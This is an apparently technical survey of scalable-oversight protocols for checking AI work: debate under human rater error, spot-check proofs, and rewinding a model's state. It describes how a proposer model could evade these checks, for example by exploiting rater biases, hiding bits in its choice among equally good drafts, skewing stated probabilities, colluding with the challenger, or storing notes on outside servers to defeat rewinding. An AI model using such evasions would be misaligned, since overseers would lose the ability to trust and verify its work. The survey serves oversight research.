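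For some errors, reading the whole argument makes no difference or even does harm. A physicist who believed in the aether would have accepted it on page 1 and again on page 1,000. Someone reading a thousand-page contract gets tired, and by page 700 may trust its author too much to read closely. A rater who spends five minutes on a single clause they know is disputed is more likely to notice a wrong word in it. One could test whether reading in full helps or hurts overall by giving the same false arguments to people who read them in full and to raters who see only the disputed step.

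### If people are wrong about only a few questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random disagreement between people, but not for errors they share. They leave open whether debate can cope with an oracle that gives wrong answers to a randomly selected subset of queries, and whether it can cope with errors on an arbitrary subset of limited size.

Random errors would be fairly easy to correct if they depended on the wording of a question. Suppose raters are wrong about a random 1% of questions. Repeating a question wouldn't help, but M could ask it in seven different wordings and take the majority answer. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of misleading people, the majority will be wrong about once in three million questions, which is good enough for an argument of 100,000 steps. But someone who forgets about compounding will forget about it in all seven wordings. To rely on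 this method, researchers would have to show that people's errors are scattered across wordings and not tied to certain subjects.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, deals with the harder case, where the errors could be anywhere. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He then adds a rule that lets the challenger overrule the raters:

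1. The challenger chooses a class of questions that makes up at most a share ε of all questions.
2. Whenever the judge asks a question from this class, the challenger may replace the raters' answer with any answer it likes.

With unlimited computing power on both sides, the proposer wins if and only if it has an argument that survives errors on any set of questions that makes up no more than a share ε of the total. In the supply contract, the challenger could choose questions about repeated percentage increases and correct the raters' answer about the fee. The developers don't have to know which questions people get wrong, because the challenger can choose exactly those questions if they are within the limit ε. No false argument that depends on those errors can then win.

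The disadvantage is that true arguments must also survive a challenger who can replace correct answers with wrong ones. If M approves a contract only when every clause passes, the challenger can defeat any contract by overruling the raters on a single clause. An honest proposer therefore needs an argument with enough independent support to hold up despite some wrong answers.

How many answers the challenger can change also depends on which questions ε is a share of. Checking a contract of 3,000 passages for conflicts between any two of them takes about 4.5 million comparisons. If ε is 1% of these, the challenger can change about 45,000 answers. If ε is 1% of all the questions people might answer about contracts, the challenger can probably change every answer about this contract.

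Wei Dai made this objection in a comment on Irving's post, using a different example, a debate about whether a certain computer program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs. The challenger could therefore overrule every useful answer, and the proposer would have a very hard time unless it could prove its claim without the oracle. Dai's objection assumes that the challenger chooses its class after seeing the program, as it does in the practical version of Irving's protocol.

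Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally receive and those that come up once the models have learned to debate well. People might be wrong about only 0.1% of normal questions but about most of the questions in debates between trained models, because the models may learn to steer debates towards unusual questions. Developers can observe the trained models to see which questions come up, but they would still need to know how often people are wrong about those questions. Further training could also change which questions come up.

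The class of questions is also far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger, which he calls Cliff, after it has seen the problem. Cliff labels each of the judge's questions as inside or outside the class, and keeps no memory of the question afterwards. Developers can test a random sample of questions to check that Cliff puts no more than a fraction ε of them in the class. This keeps the class fixed without anyone having to list it. But Cliff has to work out much of its strategy before the debate begins, which may be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to build up the class gradually instead, because different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions. The rule's guarantees are also less clear when the models have limited computing power.

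Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are often unknown. Irving replied that in some cases larger teams of experts with more time could provide more accurate answers. Developers could also raise ε until the models stopped making progress on useful work, and then lower it a little. This would give as much protection as the work allows, but it wouldn't show that people's actual error rate is below ε. The original theorem for debates with human error would need both a way to show this and a protocol that efficient models can play.

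UK AISI lists a similar open problem for prover-estimator debate, which is how to let the estimator prevent questions that exploit human bias. A simple rule may be enough when developers already know about a weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training models with feedback from an AI judge, the judge's instructions for mathematical questions include rejecting any solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the debater might cite results that don't exist. This rule also excludes some correct solutions, and it doesn't protect against weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

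### What "good human input" would require

In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues explicitly assume "good human input", meaning that people's verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up. Because a model simulates the human judge in the sketch, they need evidence that people's shared errors are limited and that the simulation doesn't differ too much from people's judgement. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

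Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to test the claim about people. In mathematics, developers can compare people's verdicts with known answers, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. In those subjects, developers can at least check whether people show biases that psychologists know about. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that other biases may go unnoticed and that nobody knows what error rate would be low enough.

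The rate at which raters accept false arguments would probably have to be very low, because training pushes the proposer towards the ones they accept. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need to test the raters on about 30,000 false arguments, and the raters would have to reject every one. A random sample of false arguments wouldn't be enough, so the test arguments would have to come from a model trained just as hard to fool the raters.

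Experiments with today's models may also overstate how well people will judge later ones. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to help people evaluate a model's answers. They found that people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Raters' success at catching mistakes today is therefore weak evidence that they will catch the mistakes of a model that knows more than they do.

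Bowkis and colleagues propose tests that avoid some of these problems. In one, non-experts would judge tasks that are hard for them but easy for experts, and the experts' answers would show how often the non-experts were wrong. In another, one team would have a model hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI assistance. This would show which kinds of errors people miss when someone is exploiting their weaknesses.

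Another paper, *Can we trust the judge*, proposes analysing raters' verdicts with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures separately how well people tell true from false and how readily they say yes. If raters approve too readily, clearer instructions or a higher threshold may help, but if they can't tell false steps from true ones, they need more context or more expertise.

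Buhl and colleagues are tentatively optimistic, partly because they restrict their sketch to AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. People are probably less prone to moral or emotional bias on the remaining questions, though they still make errors of reasoning. Buhl and colleagues also hope to improve raters' judgement with better tools and a better choice of judges. A contract review doesn't fit their restriction, because whether a clause is fair to the supplier is partly a value judgement.

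### Choosing among solutions that all pass

Even if raters never made a mistake, the proposer could still misuse its freedom to choose. Suppose a model drafts a thousand contracts, and each has to name an arbitrator to settle disputes. Five arbitrators are equally suitable, so any of them passes the check. If the model always names the same one, that person will decide every dispute over these contracts. Nobody can object to any single contract, because every step of the argument for it is correct.

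Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search*. Their example is a model that gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. A model could also use its choices to pass on hidden information. If there are 1,024 equally good drafts of a contract, the choice of one can carry 10 bits. A thousand such contracts can carry 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of text.

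Ideally, the model would choose at random among all equally good solutions. Pfau and Irving considered enforcing this with the fingerprints that a hash function produces. Developers could accept only solutions whose fingerprint starts with, say, ten zeros. But UK AISI points out that a model could keep its favourite arbitrator and reword the contract until the fingerprint fits, which would take about 1,024 attempts. Requiring more zeros doesn't solve this, because a long text may contain thousands of bits of free choice, and no efficient method can find a solution whose fingerprint starts with thousands of zeros.

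They propose a game between two models instead:

1. The challenger secretly divides all possible solutions into "harmful" and "harmless" ones, in any way it likes.
2. The proposer offers a solution.
3. If the solution counts as harmless, the proposer wins.
4. If it counts as harmful, the challenger wins only if it can produce a harmless solution that is about as good.

In the example with five arbitrators, the challenger does best by counting only one as harmless. If the proposer always names the same arbitrator, the challenger can pick a different one and win every time. If the proposer chooses at random, it wins at least a fifth of the time whatever the challenger does, which is the best it can guarantee. Each arbitrator then gets about 200 of the thousand contracts. The challenger doesn't need to know that the proposer secretly prefers someone, or why.

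Pfau and Irving start with the modest goal that at most half of the solutions are bad. To reach it, they assume that every bad solution has a good one close to it that scores about as well, such as the same program without its security hole. If the proposer chooses at random from all high-scoring solutions, at least half of its choices will be good. That may be enough to keep a model from pursuing one secret aim across many tasks, but it is far from enough if a single hidden security hole can cause a disaster.

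A commenter on the post argued that the game could make a well-behaved model worse. The challenger could label all good solutions as "harmful", and the proposer would sometimes have to offer bad ones to avoid losing. One of the authors replied that most ways of dividing up the solutions have nothing to do with harm, so the challenger would mainly force harmless variation. The author also conceded that preventing all harmful solutions would take a very strong assumption, which probably doesn't hold for hidden security holes in code.

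It is also unclear whether training can find the equilibrium, since the argument for it assumes unlimited computing power. To make the game easier to learn, Pfau and Irving suggest that the challenger describe its division in a short prompt. This would focus the challenger on meaningful differences, such as which arbitrator a contract names, rather than trivial ones, such as variable names in a program. The two models might also share a harmful aim and cooperate. One of the authors said that a convincing test would be to train a model to write insecure code and then see whether the game brings the rate of security holes back to normal.

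The critic preferred to penalise the model for departing from what a capable person would have written. That would discourage strange choices directly, but it requires people who can do the task well. Pfau and Irving don't want to rely on having such people for the AI research they have in mind.

In the stochastic protocol, the proposer has some freedom even after it has chosen a witness. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the protocol lets the proposer's stated probabilities differ slightly from the true ones. The proposer could state them all a little too high if the answer to some unrelated question is yes, and a little too low if it is no. Each round reveals very little about that answer, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the proposer can still win the debate.

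Holland and colleagues suggest checking whether the stated probabilities lean in the same direction over many rounds. This makes such a signal harder to send but gives the judge more work. However, the check only examines the probabilities, and a proposer that always prefers the same arbitrator can state them all accurately.

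## Checking the argument with one model instead of two

Both kinds of debate rely on a second model that argues against the first. But in the early 1990s, complexity theorists showed that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier without an opponent. In such an interactive proof (IP), the verifier questions the prover and then accepts or rejects its claim. Their best-known theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers the same class of questions as the 2018 debate proposal. If the theorem applied to contracts, we could check them without a challenger.

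### How a judge can catch a lone liar

In the debate about the number of primes below 2ⁿ, the proposer splits a false total into two halves and the challenger says which half is wrong. Without a challenger, the judge would have to guess which half to check. If only one half is wrong in each round, the judge would follow the error through all hundred rounds about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

Interactive proofs avoid this guessing by turning the question into algebra. "True" becomes 1, "false" becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 7.

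For example, there are three ways to make "x or y" true. Suppose a dishonest prover claims there are four:

1. The judge asks for a formula that gives the number of ways for each value of x. The true formula is x + 1, which gives 1 for x = 0 and 2 for x = 1. These add up to 3, so the prover has to send a false formula, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 7. The false formula gives 15, while the true one gives 8. The prover now has to defend the claim that 7 + y − 7y adds up to 15 over y = 0 and y = 1.
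3. The prover sends another false formula, such as 7 + y, which gives 7 and 8.
4. The judge picks a random number for y, say 3, and works out 7 + 3 − 21 = −11 without the prover's help. The prover's formula gives 10, so the judge rejects the claim.

The formulas x + 1 and 2x + 1 agree only at x = 0. In general, two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points. If the judge picks at random from a million numbers, a lying prover therefore has at most d chances in a million of going undetected in each round.

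The original proof of the PCP theorem uses similar algebra. The prover encodes the record of a computation with polynomials, so that one false step changes a large share of the encoded text. A verifier who reads a few random places in that text then has a real chance of noticing the error.

### Why this fails with human judgement

At the end of an interactive proof, the judge has to evaluate the original formula at points like x = 7 and y = 3. This is quick if the formula is explicit. But if the formula includes a question to a human rater, x and y are bits in the text of that question. Setting them to 7 and 3 doesn't produce a text, so the rater has no question to read.

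In complexity theory, a result relativises if it stays true when everyone gets access to the same black box, whatever is inside it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem relativises. The 2018 debate result does, because the challenger leads the judge to an ordinary question that a person can answer. UK AISI therefore uses a rule of thumb, quoted in *How to Avoid Debate*, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

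This rule makes sense when people are the judges, but developers often replace them with a reward model. That model is a neural network, so its calculations are explicit and the classical theorems apply to them. A proof could then establish what the reward model would output, though not whether people would agree.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) showed that better algebra can't solve the general problem. The paper considers a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and gives the same answer whenever that question is repeated. For computations that query this oracle, no single prover can convince a verifier who does much less work than the computation. This holds even if the two exchange many messages, and even if the verifier only has to avoid being fooled by provers with limited computing power.

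Suppose M asks 100,000 questions and accepts if the number of yes answers is even. A judge who has checked 99,999 answers still has no idea whether M accepts, because that depends on the last answer, which can't be predicted from the others. With a challenger, the judge needs to check only the answer that the challenger says is false.

Human judgement is much less random than this. A rater who accepts one indemnity clause will probably accept a similar one. Barbara and colleagues contrast their result with such proofs that researchers have built for other kinds of oracle. A protocol with a single model therefore has to assume something about the oracle or M.

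### Spot checks for robust procedures

*How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, offers a protocol for each kind of assumption. Unlike debate, these protocols can expose a false claim without help from an honest model.

M is assumed to be ε-robust, meaning that its verdict stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. A changed answer may alter M's later queries, so an answer counts as changed only if it differs from the oracle's own answer to the query M actually makes.

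Robustness makes a simple protocol possible:

1. The proposer writes down an answer to every question that M asks.
2. A program runs M with these answers and confirms that it accepts.
3. The judge picks some of the questions at random and puts them to raters.
4. If the raters' answer to any of them differs from the proposer's, the judge rejects.

If M should have rejected, the proposer must have falsified more than a fraction ε of the answers. The probability that t random checks miss all of them is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With ε = 1%, 180 checks bring this below one in six, and about 690 bring it below one in a thousand. The same number of checks is enough for ten thousand questions or ten million. At five minutes each, 180 checks take 15 hours. A full review of 100,000 steps would take about 8,300 hours, and a debate would take five minutes.

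An honest proposer can make a few mistakes here and still pass, whereas in a debate one wrong entry is enough to lose. If the proposer predicts raters with 99.9% accuracy, it passes 180 checks about 84% of the time. The judge could also run 1,000 checks and allow up to five mismatches. This proposer would then almost always pass, while one that falsified 1% of the answers would pass only about 7% of the time.

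The protocol treats raters as an oracle with fixed answers. If 90% of raters agree on each question, using a single rater per question would produce about 18 mismatches in 180 checks even with a perfect proposer. The judge could instead take a majority vote among eleven raters on each question. A perfect proposer would then pass about 95% of the time, but the checks would take 165 hours.

In step 2, a computer has to repeat all of M's ordinary calculations. This is easy for 100,000 steps but may be too much for very long computations, so the protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* save the judge this work too. Once the proposer has filled in the raters' answers, M no longer contains a black box, so a classical proof can show that M accepts with those answers.

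In the most efficient version, the proposer first sends a short fingerprint (a hash) of its list of answers. It then proves that M accepts with the answers that produced this fingerprint. Finally, the judge picks 2/ε entries at random, and the proposer reveals them. The fingerprint prevents the proposer from changing its answers after learning which ones the judge will check. This version assumes that the proposer can't break the hash function, so it protects only against models with limited computing power.

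Another version needs no cryptography and works even against a proposer with unlimited computing power, but it requires more human judgements if questions depend on earlier answers. If a review has a chain of 1,000 questions, each depending on the answer before it, the bound on the number of judgements is about 1,000 times higher. This could cancel out the savings in a contract review that often refers back to earlier findings.

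### Oracles that follow a formula

The other assumption in *How to Avoid Debate* is that a low-degree polynomial describes all of the oracle's answers. If so, one query is enough, and M doesn't have to be robust.

The proposer constructs a polynomial G that passes through all the questions, so that G(1) is the first question and G(2) the second, and a polynomial F that does the same for the answers. After the proposer has committed to both, the judge picks a random number u, asks the oracle about G(u), and rejects if the oracle's answer isn't F(u). Even one false answer makes F differ from the correct polynomial, and two different polynomials agree on few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 1,000 and 2¹²⁸ numbers to choose from, the probability that the judge misses a false answer is below one in 10²⁹.

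A rater can't take part in this because G(u) is a mixture of all the questions and almost never a text. Databases are more suitable because there is a standard way to extend any database to a polynomial. In the caffeine example, the method could cover the literature search. But answering at a random point requires combining all the database's entries, so the judge needs a trustworthy operator to do this. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the result as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

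### Rewinding the model

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with control over the model. A developer can save a model's state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask a different question, without the model remembering the first. A client can't reset a stranger's server this way. Cross-examination works in much the same way, but uses separate copies of the model instead of resets.

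Their protocol goes as follows:

1. The proposer runs M and encodes the full record so that any change to it would alter a large share of the encoded text. It keeps this text to itself.
2. The judge saves the proposer's state.
3. Whenever the judge needs a symbol of the encoded text, the judge restores the saved state and asks for that symbol.
4. From a few symbols, the judge confirms that the record is a correct run of M with the recorded answers.
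5. The judge picks some of M's questions at random, recovers the recorded answers and compares them with those of raters.

If the proposer could remember earlier requests, it could adapt each reply to them. The resets prevent this, so the proposer might as well have written down the whole text in advance. (The full protocol has several rounds of this kind, and the judge saves the state in each.)

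Guan and colleagues prove that a correct claim always passes and that a false one passes with probability at most 1/3, even if the model has unlimited computing power. This bound allows 1/12 for an invalid record that looks valid, 1/12 for mistakes in recovering entries, and 1/6 for spot checks that miss every false answer. The judge needs about 1.8/ε human judgements, or 180 if ε is 1%. Repeating the check seven times reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in 2,000 and requires 1,260 judgements.

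The judge's computing time hardly depends on how long M runs, apart from a one-time preparation for each M. The proposer's time is proportional to the length of the computation.

Guan and colleagues' theorem also requires M to be robust only on the draft under review, whereas *How to Avoid Debate* requires M to be robust on every input. The stronger requirement is unrealistic for contracts because there will nearly always be some borderline draft whose outcome a single answer can change. Even with the weaker requirement, though, the judge may not know whether the draft under review is borderline.

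They also show that two copies of a model that can't communicate with each other could replace rewinding, but less efficiently. In their general conversion, one copy answers all the judge's questions and the other answers just one of them, as a consistency check. If the judge asks 1,000 questions, the upper bound on the error rises from 33% to 99.93%. The judge would have to repeat the procedure about 1,650 times to bring the bound back to 33%.

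One reason they give for avoiding cryptography is that AI is casting doubt on the assumptions behind it. They cite the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a claimed faster attack on elliptic curves, which much of today's encryption relies on. Both results are still under review and neither attacks hash functions, but they are a reason to prefer a guarantee that doesn't depend on such assumptions.

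**Storage outside the model.** The guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the judge doesn't rewind. For instance, an agent with internet access could record each question on another server, read its notes after the reset, and adapt its answers to the symbols the judge had already seen. The judge has to cut off such access or reset the other storage too. The saved state also has to include the source of the model's random choices.

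A judge with enough disk space can avoid this problem by storing the whole encoded text before asking any questions. The proposer can't change the text after that, whatever notes it keeps. Guan and colleagues derive their protocol from a proof system of this kind, but use rewinding to avoid transferring or storing such a long text.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task based on the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle is an image classifier that takes six pixels of a handwritten digit and outputs whether its guess would be a certain number, such as 5. M queries the oracle on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and accepts the number if most answers are yes.

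As the number of questions grew from 256 to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), with the error set at about one in a trillion, the judge's median number of oracle queries stayed between 74 and 80, at about 76. This follows from the robustness of M, which had a median between 0.30 and 0.32. If a false verdict requires 31% of the answers to be wrong, each random check has a 69% chance of missing the wrong answers, and the chance that 77 checks all miss them is 0.69⁷⁷, which is below one in a trillion. At the same error, a procedure with ε = 1% would need about 2,800 queries.

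| Questions M asks | Median queries by the judge | Judge's computing time, compared with running M directly |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| about 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| about 4 million | 76 | 1.2 times as long |
| about 17 million | 78 | 0.39 times as long |
| about 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

Checking becomes faster than running M directly at about seven million questions. This comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so M only had to look them up. If each answer took a person five minutes, asking 76 questions instead of 256 would already save 15 hours. At the largest sizes, the proposer's work took about 60 times as long as running M.

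The experiment shows that the protocol runs but provides little evidence that it would be useful for oversight. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that, for a simple majority, the judge could estimate the result without the proposer, using about as many random questions. The protocol becomes necessary when M processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, which M didn't do here. They also selected 50 images for which M was robust, and the proposer was an ordinary program rather than a language model. They didn't count the work of saving and restoring its state, although copying a real model's state takes time.

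A separate test without an oracle compared rewinding with Flock, a recent cryptographic proof system. The rewound prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, partly because it didn't have to compute hashes. It could also use a weaker security setting, because a cheating prover gets only one attempt while the judge is watching, but with Flock it can keep trying in private until it finds a proof that passes.

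### One wrong step

*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few wrong answers could reverse doesn't mean much. This argument works well for surveys of evidence but not for contracts or proofs, because one disastrous clause can ruin a contract even if the other 2,999 passages are fine.

If M accepts a contract only when all 100,000 steps of the review hold, the proposer may have to falsify only one answer. Random checks will almost certainly miss it, so they protect the client against a sloppy draft but not against one well-placed error.

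*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making M robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This corrects scattered mistakes by raters, but it hardly hinders a proposer that concentrates its lies on one step. Suppose M collects 207 answers on each of the 100,000 steps, and 90% of raters see that the false step is wrong. The proposer then has to change only 83 answers to reverse the vote on that step. Those are about one in 250,000 of the 20.7 million answers, so the judge would need more judgements to catch one than there are steps.

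The same votes were enough to satisfy the stochastic debate's Lipschitz condition, which limits the effect of small errors in every probability. A debate doesn't need robustness, which limits the effect of large errors in a few answers, because the challenger points to the step with the large error.

### Many independent reasons

Spot checks work much better when a conclusion has broad support. Suppose a proposer claims that courts usually enforce a certain clause. M queries 10,000 rulings and accepts if the court enforced the clause in more than half of them. If the true share is only 30%, the proposer has to misreport over 2,000 rulings, and nine checks catch this with probability above 5/6. If the true share is 49%, the judge needs about 180 checks. If it is just below 50%, the proposer needs only one or two false answers, and the judge would have to check almost every ruling.

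The judge can handle such borderline cases by requiring a margin. Suppose M accepts only if the proposer reports that courts enforced the clause in at least 60% of the rulings. If no more than 10% of the reports are false, the true share is at least 50%. Eighteen checks are enough to catch a proposer that misreports more than 10% of the rulings, again with probability above 5/6. But a proposer whose honest figure is 55% can't get its correct claim accepted.

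Prover-estimator debate favours the same kind of argument, because its stability condition also fails when every step has to hold. Full-transcript debate is the only one of these protocols that can accept a long chain of human judgements after checking just one of them, but it needs a challenger that will find a flaw if there is one and report it.

A developer who doubts the challenger could run the debate and also have raters check 180 random steps. If the two models cooperate, or if the challenger is too weak, the random checks still limit how many false steps a draft can contain. They won't detect a lone false step that the challenger fails to point out.

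None of the protocols detects an error that most raters share. All of them also need a checking procedure M or some other argument that people could check in steps. *How to Avoid Debate* lists as an open problem those tasks for which nobody can write such a procedure.

| Protocol | What it assumes | Human judgements | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-transcript debate | The proposer can write out every step, and the challenger can find a false one | One if raters always agree, about five with 90% majorities; with random answers, a constant that may run into the millions | Arguments too long to write out, and drafts whose flaw the challenger misses or conceals |
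| Prover-estimator debate | Two models of similar ability, and an argument that stays convincing if some subclaims are doubtful | One per debate, but training needs many debates if the argument has many levels | True claims that have only unstable arguments, such as long proofs in which every step must hold |
| One model with spot checks | A false verdict requires more than a share ε of false answers; also secure hash functions, full control over the model's memory, or enough storage for the whole record | About 1.8/ε for an error of 1/3, or 180 if ε is 1% | Arguments that one or a few false steps can overturn |
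| One model with a low-degree oracle | A polynomial describes the oracle's answers, and the proposer can't break the cryptography | None; one query to the oracle | Anything that depends on a person's judgement |
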